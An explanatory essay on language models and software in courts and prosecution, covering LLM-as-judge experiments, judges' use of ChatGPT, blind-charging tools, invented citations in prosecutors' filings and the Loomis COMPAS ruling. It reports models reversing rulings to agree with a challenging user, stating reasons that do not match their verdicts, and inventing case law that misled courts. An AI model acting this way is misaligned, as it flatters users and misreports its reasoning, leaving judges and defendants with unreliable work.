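A risk score gives the judge a number, and she still has to work out what follows from it. A language model asked for a ruling writes an argument that summarises the facts, selects legal rules, applies them and names a winner, which is most of what a judge does to decide a case. This draft can influence a judge even if she rejects its conclusion. For example, if it calls a payment a loan, she may keep thinking of it as a loan while she decides whether anyone has to repay it.

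Language models are also less consistent than risk scores. The PSA gives the same score every time court staff enter the same nine facts. A language model usually chooses each word fragment of its answer partly at random from the likely options, so the same question can produce different answers. Rewording the question can also change the answer. Researchers testing a model as a judge therefore run the same case many times, change one detail and count the rulings.

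### Precedent and sympathy

The best-known experiment used a simulated war crimes appeal that legal scholars had already given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal was based on real proceedings at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The scholars varied whether the papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, the earlier rulings a court is supposed to follow. Sympathy influenced the judges and precedent made no clear difference, even though, of the two, only precedent should have affected how they read the law.

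In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the opposite result from the judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's rulings, and sympathy hardly affected them. Law students in the same experiment had also followed precedent. Posner and Saran then reworded the instructions in several ways to make the model rule more like the judges, but none of them worked.

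The experiment had only 31 judges, about eight for each of the four versions of the case, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent. The judges also knew that their answers would not send anyone to prison.

OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on a case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. The question was whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a claim over a car accident. Some participants had to apply a fixed rule, and others a flexible standard that left more to their judgement. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time under both. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the judges' answers were inconsistent,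 and some judges made factual or legal mistakes.

Both of those models have successors, so current ones should do at least as well on this kind of question. But it is a technical question whose answer a reader can look up, and judges often leave such points to their law clerks. A perfect score on it is weak evidence of how a model would decide a dispute in which the witnesses contradict each other or the statute is vague.

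### Is strict rule-following a merit?

Posner doesn't conclude that the models would make better judges. In his lecture, he pointed out that law students apply rules just as rigidly as the models do, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

There is a good case that the law requires rigidity. Two defendants who did the same thing should get the same reading of the statute, even if one is more likeable. People can also plan around a rule only if courts apply it. If the rule is too harsh, the legislature can change it for everyone, whereas a sympathetic judge relaxes it only for the people she likes.

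The opposing argument is that no legislature foresees everything. A bylaw that bans vehicles from a park, read literally, keeps out an ambulance. Judges have long softened rules in such cases, and legislators may have written some rules broadly expecting this. If courts stopped doing it, the law would become harsher without anyone having voted for the change.

Whether a judge or a model should give weight to a sympathetic fact depends largely on whether the law makes that fact relevant. In the war crimes appeal, the defendant's personality had no bearing on whether the lower court had applied the law correctly, so a judge who gave it weight made a legal error. At sentencing, the law requires judges to consider factors such as remorse, age and previous good character, so a model that ignored them would be breaking the rules. Neither experiment involved sentencing, so neither shows how the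 models would treat sympathetic facts that are legally relevant. The car accident case raises a similar problem, because Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error but accept that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using discretion that the standard gives her.

Posner suggests that the models learned their formalism from what he calls the "official story" of law. The models train on published opinions, in which judges almost always write that the law led them to the result, whatever else influenced them. On this view, a model has learned how judges justify their decisions, which may differ from how they reach them.

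A model that decides cases consistently will also repeat its mistakes. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that models from different companies agree with each other on legal questions far more than people do. It also draws on a study by Choi, who asked people and models about the ordinary meaning of contested statements, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the average human answer by about 20 to 24 percentage points, similar to the typical individual, who missed it by 21 to 23. But people miss in different directions, so two judges may make opposite mistakes, and an appeal court can compare their decisions. If every court used the same model, they would all make the same mistake, and it would look like settled law.

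### Cases on which judges disagree

A judge has to be open to argument without simply rewarding the more skilful lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this on 15 cases in which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model configurations, some of them the same model with more or less time to reason, then acted as judges. Each read the facts and one argument from each side, and named the winner.

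Every advocate appeared at random on either side of each case. If the quality of the argument made no difference, each would win about half of its contests. Suttle and Lillis measure how far the results depart from half:

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for the two advocates, and n is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests and the other wins 25, persuadability is 50 divided by 200, or 0.25, which is the distance between 75 percent and an even split.

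All 20 configurations could be persuaded to some extent. The stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 percent of contests on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won between 63 and just over 90 percent of its contests against the weakest. The table gives results for five of the judges. Its first two columns are calculated from the published scores for advocates who saw only the facts of the case.

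| Model acting as judge | Stronger advocate wins, on average | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Ruling changes when the order is reversed | Ruling changes when only the losing side argues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (chat) | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
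| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano reversed 58 percent of its rulings when the parties and their arguments swapped places, more than the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. It appears in the first two columns to be the hardest model to persuade, but it resisted the better advocate because it could not distinguish better advocates from worse ones. A court that chose its software by the first column alone would therefore pick the worst-performing model in the table.

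Some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. When nobody argued, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer in 92 percent of runs, so two identical runs could disagree up to 15 percent of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), more than the 11 percent of rulings it reversed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives at most 6 percent, but it reversed 18 percent of its rulings, so the order probably mattered. The psychologist Andy Wills and his co-authors note that even human legal professionals are influenced by the order in which they receive evidence.

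Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed its ruling 11 percent of the time when given only the losing side's argument, but 55 percent of the time when given its own earlier ruling followed by the same argument as a reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to training that rewards agreement with the user. A judge who objects to a chatbot's first answer is in much the same position as the user in that test, and might take the changed answer as a sign that she was right.

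The better advocate may deserve to win if it finds a legal point that the other missed. To check this, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the lawyers' arguments in the real case. This helped in all eight pairings they tried, but only slightly. They also asked two law graduates to compare arguments. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the models did. The models consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate put it last. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 comparisons, so their ratings are a weak benchmark for the models. Still, if a court used one of these models, a party could gain from discovering which style of argument it favours.

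No human judges decided the same cases, so the study can't show whether people would resist a skilful advocate any better than the models did. The models are also already out of date. Google withdrew the Gemini 3 Pro preview before the study was complete, and OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have released newer models.

### Victims, employers and expert witnesses

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, altered facts about the people in a case and left out the lawyers. The models were ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking), DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of them now have successors. Liu worked alone, at a high school in New Jersey, and ran each question ten times, so only large differences deserve much weight. The human figures come from separate earlier studies.

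The largest difference came from the employer's prestige. In a discrimination case with identical facts, the models awarded employees about 1.6 to 3 times as much when the employer was a prestigious company, and the comparable figure for humans was 3. This may not be pure prejudice, since a model could reasonably assume that a prestigious company is richer, and some damages depend on the defendant's wealth. The spread of the awards is harder to defend. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

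The models also raised their ratings of a victim's moral character at least as much as people did. On a nine-point scale, they rated a student 0.5 to 1.9 points higher when a classmate had broken her iPad than when the iPad was intact. People in an earlier study rated her 0.5 points higher. An expert witness's university affected the models' ratings less than people's. When the expert came from Ohio State instead of Yale, the models rated a death sentence 0.1 to 0.6 points more likely on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 points in the human study.

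Liu also reports that the models, unlike people, did not rate a sexual assault victim lower if she had consented to some intimacy beforehand. The evidence for this is thin. Only the two ChatGPT versions answered both forms of the question, and both gave the woman the maximum score of 9 each time, which left no room for a difference to appear. The other three models gave no usable answer to the version in which she had never consented, and a criminal court could hardly rely on software that declines to discuss a sexual assault.

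### A judgment that looked right

A judge has to decide who wins and write reasons that will survive an appeal. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the 2025 examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, took it after the human candidates had finished, under the same time limits. The models could search statutes and past rulings, but the human candidates worked from memory.

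GPT-4.1 answered 74 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. In the written part, each model had to draft a judgment on a disputed tender, which the official examiners marked. GPT-4.1 got 37 points out of 100, Claude 30 and Bielik 8, all below the pass mark of 50. All three scored zero for their use of legal provisions because they cited articles that did not exist or applied real ones to the wrong point. Bielik also dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding.

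GPT-4.1 and Claude lost few marks for language, and this worried Karp and colleagues more than the low total scores did. The drafts looked so much like professional judgments that the examiners found them convincing at first and noticed the mistakes only when they read closely.

The models did much better at routine checks. Across 101 past cases, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 98.6 percent of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the appellant had notified the public body. Newer models would probably score higher on the written paper too, but their better writing could make the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

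### How judges and arbitrators have used language models

Colin Birss, a judge of the Court of Appeal in England and a specialist in intellectual property, is one of the few judges who have publicly described how they use a language model. In September 2023 he told a legal conference that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the resulting paragraph into a judgment. He said that he already knew the answer, could recognise the paragraph as acceptable and took full personal responsibility for it. He therefore still decided the case and what the law was, while ChatGPT supplied the wording of a passage he was about to write.

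Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked language models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He used the models as evidence of how people ordinarily speak. He found the answer helpful and disclosed it in a separate opinion, though the court decided the case on another issue. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) objects to this approach. It argues that any person or computer can produce words about what a policy means, but that something more is needed to make those words a legitimate legal interpretation, and that supporters of the method have not explained what that is.

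Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2024 that a judge's use of ChatGPT did not invalidate his judgment. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, had upheld an order that relieved the family of a child with autism from paying fees for his treatment. His judgment included several questions he had asked ChatGPT and its answers. One question was whether the law exempted such a child. In ruling T-323, the Constitutional Court found that Padilla had consulted ChatGPT only after reaching his decision on the law and the evidence, so the program had not replaced his own reasoning. The court also told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidance.

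In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body that resolves disputes when both sides agree to use it, opened an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties submit on documents alone. The software summarises each side's claims, lets the parties correct the summary, assesses the merits and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, can change it and issues the final award. The Association's head, Bridget McCormack, is a former chief justice of Michigan. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that McCormack's job there included reviewing complaints that lower-court judges had failed to consider key evidence, and that the AI arbitrator would not suffer from having too many cases and too little time.

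The human arbitrator formally decides everything, as Birss and Padilla did, but they had made up their minds before they used the software, whereas the arbitrator starts from a finished draft. The parties have also agreed to the arrangement, which a criminal defendant usually could not do freely. By agreeing, they accept that American courts can overturn the arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds and do not normally correct a mistake of law.

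### Is checking a draft the same as judging?

Judges have long signed opinions that their law clerks drafted. A clerk has read the file and can answer when the judge asks why the draft leaves out a witness. Posner doubts that a model can do this reliably, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer. Suttle and Lillis found a crude form of this problem, in which a model occasionally reasoned towards one party and then named the other as the winner.

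Writing an opinion also tests the decision. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they began with a conclusion and found that they couldn't justify it. Someone who edits a fluent draft may never run into that difficulty, because the draft already works around it. Readers can tell little from a finished text about how it was written. For example, Posner and Saran (2025) disclose that Claude wrote the blog post about their first experiment, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, which argues that AI should support human judgement instead of reproducing it.

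An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give one group of judges a case file and an AI draft containing a planted mistake, give another group only the file, and compare the rulings. A third group could write down a provisional decision before seeing the draft, to test whether deciding first, which the Colombian court relied on, makes a difference. No such experiment with judges or law clerks appears to have been published. The trade publication PYMNTS, citing Reuters, notes that two judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors. Such reports can't show how often reviewers catch mistakes, because the mistakes they catch seldom become public.

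The Polish examiners' marking comes closest to such a test. The examiners were specialists with a marking scheme, and they knew a machine had written the drafts. The drafts still impressed them at first, though they eventually found the mistakes. A judge with a long list of cases may stop at her first impression, and she has no model answer to check the draft against.

A second program is not yet a good substitute for that close reading. Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the three Polish drafts, the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave the drafts 85 to 90 points out of 100. For the use of legal provisions, it gave each draft 28 out of 30, where the examiners had given zero. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested newer graders, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on legal analysis of European Court of Human Rights cases. The three graders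 ranked the systems under test in the same order, but their marks for individual cases correlated only weakly with the average human mark (0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect). Some of that gap arises because the human graders barely agreed on how comprehensive the answers were. Even so, agreement between several programs is poor evidence that a draft is sound, since they may all miss the same errors.

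### Do people find a hearing before a machine fair?

Even a program that ruled correctly would need people to accept its rulings. Research on courts has long found that people are more willing to obey a decision, including one that goes against them, if they think the procedure was fair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked members of the public to read about legal proceedings, in matters ranging from a consumer refund to a criminal sentence, and to rate how fair the procedure was. The descriptions varied in whether the judge was a person or an AI system, whether the party got a hearing, and whether the party could understand the reasons for the decision.

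People rated the human judge as fairer than the AI judge, but holding a hearing and giving intelligible reasons raised the ratings of both. An AI judge that did these two things scored about as well as a human judge who did neither. The gap came mainly from doubts that the machine would be accurate and thorough, and less from doubts that it would let people speak or understand their point of view. If that is right, public trust could rise as people come to believe that the software is accurate, even if it is not.

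In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), Yalcin and colleagues found that people recognised the lower cost and greater speed of an algorithmic judge but trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide the case. Trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases. In *Algorithms in the court* (2023), Barysė and Sarel asked about different stages of a judge's work and found that people generally thought it fairer to use algorithms for gathering information than for analysing it or choosing the outcome. This finding fits the caution of judges like Birss better than it fits a machine-drafted award.

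In all three studies, people judged imaginary cases in which they had nothing at stake. A builder who has waited a year for payment might accept a quick ruling from a machine, while a defendant facing prison might refuse one even if it was clearly explained. Posner told his audience that even in a case so close that either result would be defensible, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

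## What does automation change for prosecutors, and for cases that no jury hears?

Most people with a criminal conviction never had a judge or jury weigh the evidence against them, because they pleaded guilty. In those cases the prosecutor's choices matter most: whether to charge someone, with what, and what to offer in return for a plea. Software that influences these choices can affect far more people than software used in a courtroom, and fewer people get the chance to check it.

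### Charges, pleas and what stays out of court

American prosecutors have "nearly absolute discretion" to charge or dismiss a case, according to the Computational Policy Lab's *Blind charging*. If the man in the robbery case had been arrested in an American county, the prosecutor could charge him with robbery alone, add a count for the victim's injuries, or charge only assault. An extra charge raises the sentence he risks at trial, and the prosecutor can later offer to drop that charge.

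The US Supreme Court has allowed hard bargaining of this kind. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), a man in Kentucky faced two to ten years over a forged cheque for $88.30. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years and warned that he would otherwise charge him as a habitual offender, which meant life in prison. The man refused, lost at trial and got life, and the Court upheld the sentence. English prosecutors have less to offer. They can accept a plea to a lesser charge, but sentencing guidelines set the discount for pleading guilty, which is at most a third.

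Prosecutors use this discretion unevenly, with or without software. *Stacking the Charges* (Clark, 2026) found that prosecutors in Cook County, which includes Chicago, added more secondary charges in cases with Black defendants. Harrington and Shaffer (2026) studied North Carolina offices that assigned cases almost at random, and found that the racial gap in imprisonment depended substantially on which prosecutor got the case. A tool that made prosecutors' decisions more consistent could therefore reduce unfairness, or it could spread one office's bad habits to all the others.

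In the federal courts, nearly all convictions come from guilty pleas. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* counts 66,662 cases in fiscal year 2025, of which 65,099, or 97.7 percent, ended in a guilty plea and 1,563 in a conviction at trial. The plea share was 99.7 percent in immigration cases, 94.6 percent in robbery cases and 74.8 percent in murder cases. These figures cover only sentenced defendants and leave out dismissals and acquittals, so the overall plea share is higher than the nine in ten for all federal defendants.

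A guilty plea also removes the main opportunity to test a tool. *AI Across the Criminal Justice System* (MacKenzie and Wallace, 2026) distinguishes between software that gives police a lead and software whose output a party presents as evidence. Before a prosecutor can present a facial-recognition match to a jury as proof of identity, the judge must decide whether the method is reliable, and the defence can challenge it. If the match only leads police to a suspect who then pleads guilty, nobody presents it as evidence, so there is no hearing on its reliability. The judge who accepts the plea does not normally ask how police or prosecutors found the facts.

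The defendant may not learn about the tool either. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors must disclose evidence that is favourable to the defence and important to the outcome. But the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that, before a plea, the Constitution does not require them to disclose material that would only help discredit a witness. A prosecutor could argue that a tool's error rate is material of this kind. A defendant is even less likely to obtain the office's private estimate of its chances at trial, because lawyers on either side do not normally have to reveal how strong they think their case is.

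### Two years, or a trial that risks eight

Suppose a prosecutor offers a defendant two years, and the defendant risks eight if he goes to trial. The prosecutor puts the chance of conviction at 60 percent. A program then compares the file with past cases and estimates 80 percent. The expected sentence at trial is the chance of conviction multiplied by the sentence:

- before the tool: 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 years
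- after the tool: 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 years

The evidence is the same as before, but the two-year offer now looks more generous because it is 69 percent below the expected sentence, up from 58 percent. A prosecutor who wanted to keep the discount at 58 percent would raise the offer to two years and eight months. If the tool was wrong and the real chance was still 60 percent, a defendant who accepted that offer would serve eight extra months because of the error, and there would be no trial to expose it.

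For the defendant, the two-year offer is shorter than the expected sentence at trial if he thinks his chance of conviction is above 25 percent, since 0.25 × 8 is 2. An innocent man who put that chance at 30 percent would expect 2.4 years at trial, so on this arithmetic he should plead guilty.

The calculation treats eight years as certain after a conviction, though the judge might impose less or the jury might convict the defendant of a lesser offence. It also assumes that eight years is exactly four times as bad as two. Many people would accept a longer average sentence to avoid risking the longest one, while others would risk it for a chance of going home. The calculation leaves out the months a defendant may spend in jail waiting for trial and the effect of a criminal record on his job or immigration status. It also leaves out whether he is guilty, which a prosecutor has a duty to care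 about.

There is also reason to doubt the 80 percent figure. A program can learn how juries decide only from cases that reached a jury, and in the federal courts those are a small and unusual minority. Studies of bail have the same problem, which is known as selective labels. If the developers added guilty pleas to the data, the program would partly be predicting who gives in to a plea offer, and a prosecutor might mistake that prediction for a measure of how strong the evidence is.

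No published study appears to have measured whether estimates like those from the Dutch prosecution service's program change the offers prosecutors make, so the example shows only how they could.

### Software that hides race from the prosecutor

The best-documented charging tool withholds information from prosecutors and makes no predictions. Since January 2025, a 2022 California law has required prosecutors to make an initial charging decision without knowing anyone's race, in the hope of reducing unconscious bias.

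The Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026) sets out the steps for race-blind review. Staff or software remove direct signs of race from the narrative in the police report. A prosecutor who doesn't know the removed details reads the rest and decides whether to charge. An ordinary review of the full file follows. If the charging decision changes between the two reviews, the office must record and explain the change. Some crimes and circumstances are exempt.

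Most of the large-scale evidence concerns bc2, a free program built by academics. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood report in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) that prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. When the researchers asked California's 58 counties in early 2025, 29 said they used bc2, 17 said they used something else, five admitted that they were not complying, and seven did not reply.

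The program turns the police report into plain text, and a language model finds the narrative and replaces names, racial descriptions and places with neutral labels. This is difficult because "Will" may be a name or a verb, and "black" may describe a person or a car. In a test on 1,067 reports from across the United States, 3.3 percent of narratives still contained at least one detail that the law requires prosecutors' offices to hide.

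Even perfect redaction leaves clues about race. Walia and colleagues had a language model rate these clues, then used the ratings to predict whether the person arrested was non-white. The table shows how well the ratings predicted this within a county, measured by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Information left in the file | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.821 |
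| What California's law leaves in | 0.702 |
| What bc2 leaves in | 0.627 |
| Only basic facts, such as the alleged offence | 0.529 |

Some signal about race is unavoidable, because a prosecutor has to know what the alleged crime is. Above that minimum, California's rules leave 0.173 points of signal (0.702 − 0.529). bc2 also hides places, hairstyles and eye colour, which removes 0.075 of those points, or about 43 percent. The developers tested their own program and used some of the same reports to improve it, so outside testers might find more errors. An experienced local prosecutor might guess race better or worse than a language model.

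None of this shows that hiding race changes who is charged. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier pilot that did not substantially change charging rates, but the researchers had found little sign of racial bias in that office beforehand. A later project, also titled *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023), registered a much larger trial, with about 49,000 cases at five sites. It would randomly assign some cases to blind review and compare charging rates. It would also test whether prosecutors who see "Victim 1" instead of a name and a neighbourhood lose sympathy and charge more people. Walia and colleagues report finishing a trial of race-blind charging but do not give its results.

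The law also covers only part of a prosecutor's discretion. The blind reviewer decides whether to charge, and plea offers come later, when the prosecutor can see the whole file. In Yolo County, the first to build the software into its case system, a judge found in July 2026 that prosecutors had sought "special circumstances", which can bring life without parole, more often against Black murder defendants than against comparable defendants of other races. The Davis Vanguard's *Judge Finds Pattern of Racial Disparity in Yolo DA Charging Decisions* (2026) gives the raw numbers as six of 13 Black defendants, 14 of 30 Hispanic defendants and five of 19 white defendants. The cases ran from 2012 to 2024, and the office adopted the software only in 2021, so the ruling does not test the software. But it shows why the law's limits matter, because whether to charge someone over a killing is seldom in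 doubt, and the disparity was in the special circumstances prosecutors added.

Brendon Woods, the chief public defender in Alameda County, objects more broadly that the cases still come from neighbourhoods that police watch too heavily (Poggio, 2025, *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif*). Software that edits the police report cannot correct the decision to make the arrest. Woods also told Poggio that prosecutors eventually learn the person's race anyway.

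### When software writes or sorts the file

Prosecutors depend heavily on the police account of a crime. In *Learning About Police Bias*, Harrington and Shaffer (2026) found that introducing police body cameras in North Carolina reduced incarceration rates for Black people by 10.5 percent. With the cameras, prosecutors could compare the officer's report with video.

Some police forces now use body-camera audio to draft reports. Draft One, which the body-camera company Axon launched in 2024, turns the audio into a draft that the officer edits and signs. This saves typing, but it may weaken the report as an account separate from the recording. If the software transcribes a sentence wrongly and the officer doesn't notice, the mistake becomes part of the officer's own statement. In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would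 not accept reports written with AI, because it feared that officers would vouch for errors they had missed. California has instead required police since January 2026 to label such reports and keep the first draft, so a defence lawyer can compare it with the final version. There is little evidence on how often drafting errors reach a charging decision.

Other programs sort evidence. In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from the sample to sort the rest. MacKenzie and Wallace argue that this can speed up the search for evidence that helps the defence. But it can also hide that evidence. If the lawyers who marked the sample already suspected one man, the software may sort messages that point to someone else as irrelevant, and the prosecutor may never see them and so be unable to disclose them. MacKenzie and Wallace add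 that failing to disclose a tool's known error rates or biases may breach both *Brady* and the profession's ethical rules. An undated brief, CJTTEC's *Artificial Intelligence Applications for Criminal Courts*, notes that courts have not widely adopted many of the tools it describes, so vendors' examples are a poor guide to ordinary practice.

### Invented cases in prosecutors' filings

The clearest failures involve language models that made up legal authorities. Prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed papers with serious citation errors in four felony cases in 2025. One paper opposed the release of Kyle Kjoller, who was challenging his pretrial detention. According to the ABA Journal, the appeals court twice refused to punish the office, though it ordered a new bail hearing. In January 2026 the California Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider, according to the Daily Journal's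 *California Supreme Court steps in on AI-hallucinated prosecutor brief* (2026).

The district attorney then conceded that the Kjoller filing bore "all the markings" of AI errors and that his office was "not fully prepared", according to Government Technology's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors*. The office introduced training, told lawyers to check every citation and bought a specialist research product. In August 2026 the appeal court moved to have a judge take evidence on whether to impose sanctions. The Los Angeles Times' *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026) reports that a former prosecutor who handled three of the four cases swore that her supervisor had urged staff to use AI without any policy or training. She was in her first job after law school and said she had not known the software could invent cases. She was facing possible sanctions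 herself, and the court has not yet tested her account.

In Georgia, invented cases ended up in a judge's ruling. Hannah Payne, who is serving life for murder, had asked for a new trial. The prosecutor used AI to write briefs and a proposed order for the judge, and admitted that she had not verified the citations. The judge adopted much of the order, which contained nine citations that were false or did not support the point, according to the state supreme court's opinion in *Payne v. State*. In May 2026 that court cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new one and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Scarcella (2026) reports that the justices also urged trial judges to assume, when reading proposed orders, that AI may have helped write them.

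A judge in Kenosha County, Wisconsin, sanctioned the district attorney in February 2026 for false citations and for hiding his use of AI, which the local court required him to disclose. The judge struck the filing and also dismissed two criminal cases, but FOX6's *Kenosha County DA sanctioned; AI use called into question* attributes the dismissals to a finding that the cases should never have gone to trial.

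The closest example to a charging decision comes from England. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue a case against a boy over something he had allegedly done at 11. Her written reasons cited a nonexistent case three times, and six days later a more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision. The boy's lawyers did not discover the mistake until October, when the Crown Prosecution Service disclosed the document during a High Court challenge. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not changed the outcome. It also cites the Guardian's understanding that the false case came from an AI answer in an internet search.

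Nobody knows how often prosecutors file documents with AI errors. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, held 1,600 court documents with such errors, 1,116 of them American. Most come from lawyers who aren't prosecutors or from people representing themselves, and the database depends on volunteers who report what they find.

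### Do prosecutors stay in control?

In every example above, a prosecutor could reject what the software produced. Whether prosecutors do so depends partly on time, and there is almost no data on how long they spend checking a summary or a draft. The closest figure is for blind charging. Offices that use the academics' software told Poggio that it adds about 20 percent to the time spent on a case, but this is anecdotal. San Francisco's district attorney said she needed another $1.4 million and about seven more staff to start blind charging. Offices short of money and staff have reason to spend less time checking.

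Policy and supervision offer only partial protection. Kenosha's courts had a disclosure rule, and the district attorney broke it. The English decision had a second reviewer, who missed the invented case. Defence lawyers or judges found the known errors because anyone can look up a citation. Mistakes that an office catches itself rarely become public. Checking also takes time, and Kjoller's public defender sought $23,000 for the time spent uncovering the errors in his case, according to the ABA Journal. A defence lawyer cannot similarly check a conviction estimate she has never seen, or a message that the software ranked too low for anyone to read.

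California's charging law requires counties to keep data on how often the blind and final charging decisions differ, and each change needs a written explanation, so there is at least a record to inspect. The law does not require prosecutors to record what influenced a plea offer.

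## May a score raise a sentence without a jury?

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, so no jury weighed the evidence against him. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five crimes. He denied any part in the shooting but admitted two of the lesser charges, fleeing a police officer and driving someone else's car without consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them at sentencing. Loomis faced up to 17 years and six months.

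A corrections officer wrote a report for the judge and attached Loomis's COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk on all three of the tool's scales. The report cautioned that risk scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor still told the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

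### What Loomis objected to

Loomis appealed, arguing that he had been denied due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), though two justices wrote separate opinions.

A defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and Loomis first complained that he couldn't check the score because the company would not reveal its formula. The court held that due process was satisfied because he had seen everything the judge saw and could challenge it. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any that were wrong. He could also have argued that other facts made the score unreliable.

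In a jury trial, an American judge normally has to decide whether a scientific method is reliable before jurors hear evidence based on it. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail that test. The court did not consider the argument, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. Wisconsin had not finished checking whether the tool worked on people in the state.

Loomis also claimed a right to a sentence based on his own conduct and character. COMPAS compares a person with a group, much as a car insurer does. The state acknowledged in its own guidance that someone who is young, unemployed and first arrested early can score medium or high for violence without having committed a violent offence. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise a constitutional problem, but it thought a score considered alongside other facts gave the judge more information about the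 individual. Corrections staff were expected to disagree with the tool in about one case in ten, and the court expected judges to use their discretion too.

Loomis's last objection was to the use of gender, though nobody in court could establish how COMPAS used it. Loomis said that it counted as a risk factor, while the state said that the tool only compared men with men and women with women. The court accepted the use of gender either way, because men reoffend more often than women and a tool that ignored the difference would give inaccurate scores for both. It added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his gender. A claim under equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination, might have been stronger, but Loomis did not make one.

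### Can a written warning keep a score in its place?

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Judges also may not treat a score as the "determinative factor" in deciding whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. They must name other factors that independently support the sentence.

These limits are hard to apply together. The court approved of using low scores to keep people out of prison and of considering scores when deciding whether supervision would be safe. But a judge who decides that supervision would be unsafe has usually decided on prison. And if some defendants avoid prison because of a low score, others may go to prison because they did not have one.

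Every report that contains a COMPAS score must now carry a written warning for the judge. The warning must state that the company keeps the formula secret, that scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many people from minority groups as high risk. It must also state that nobody has completed a validation study in Wisconsin, and that the developers built the tool for treatment, supervision and parole decisions, not for sentencing. The court expected officials to update the warning as the evidence changed.

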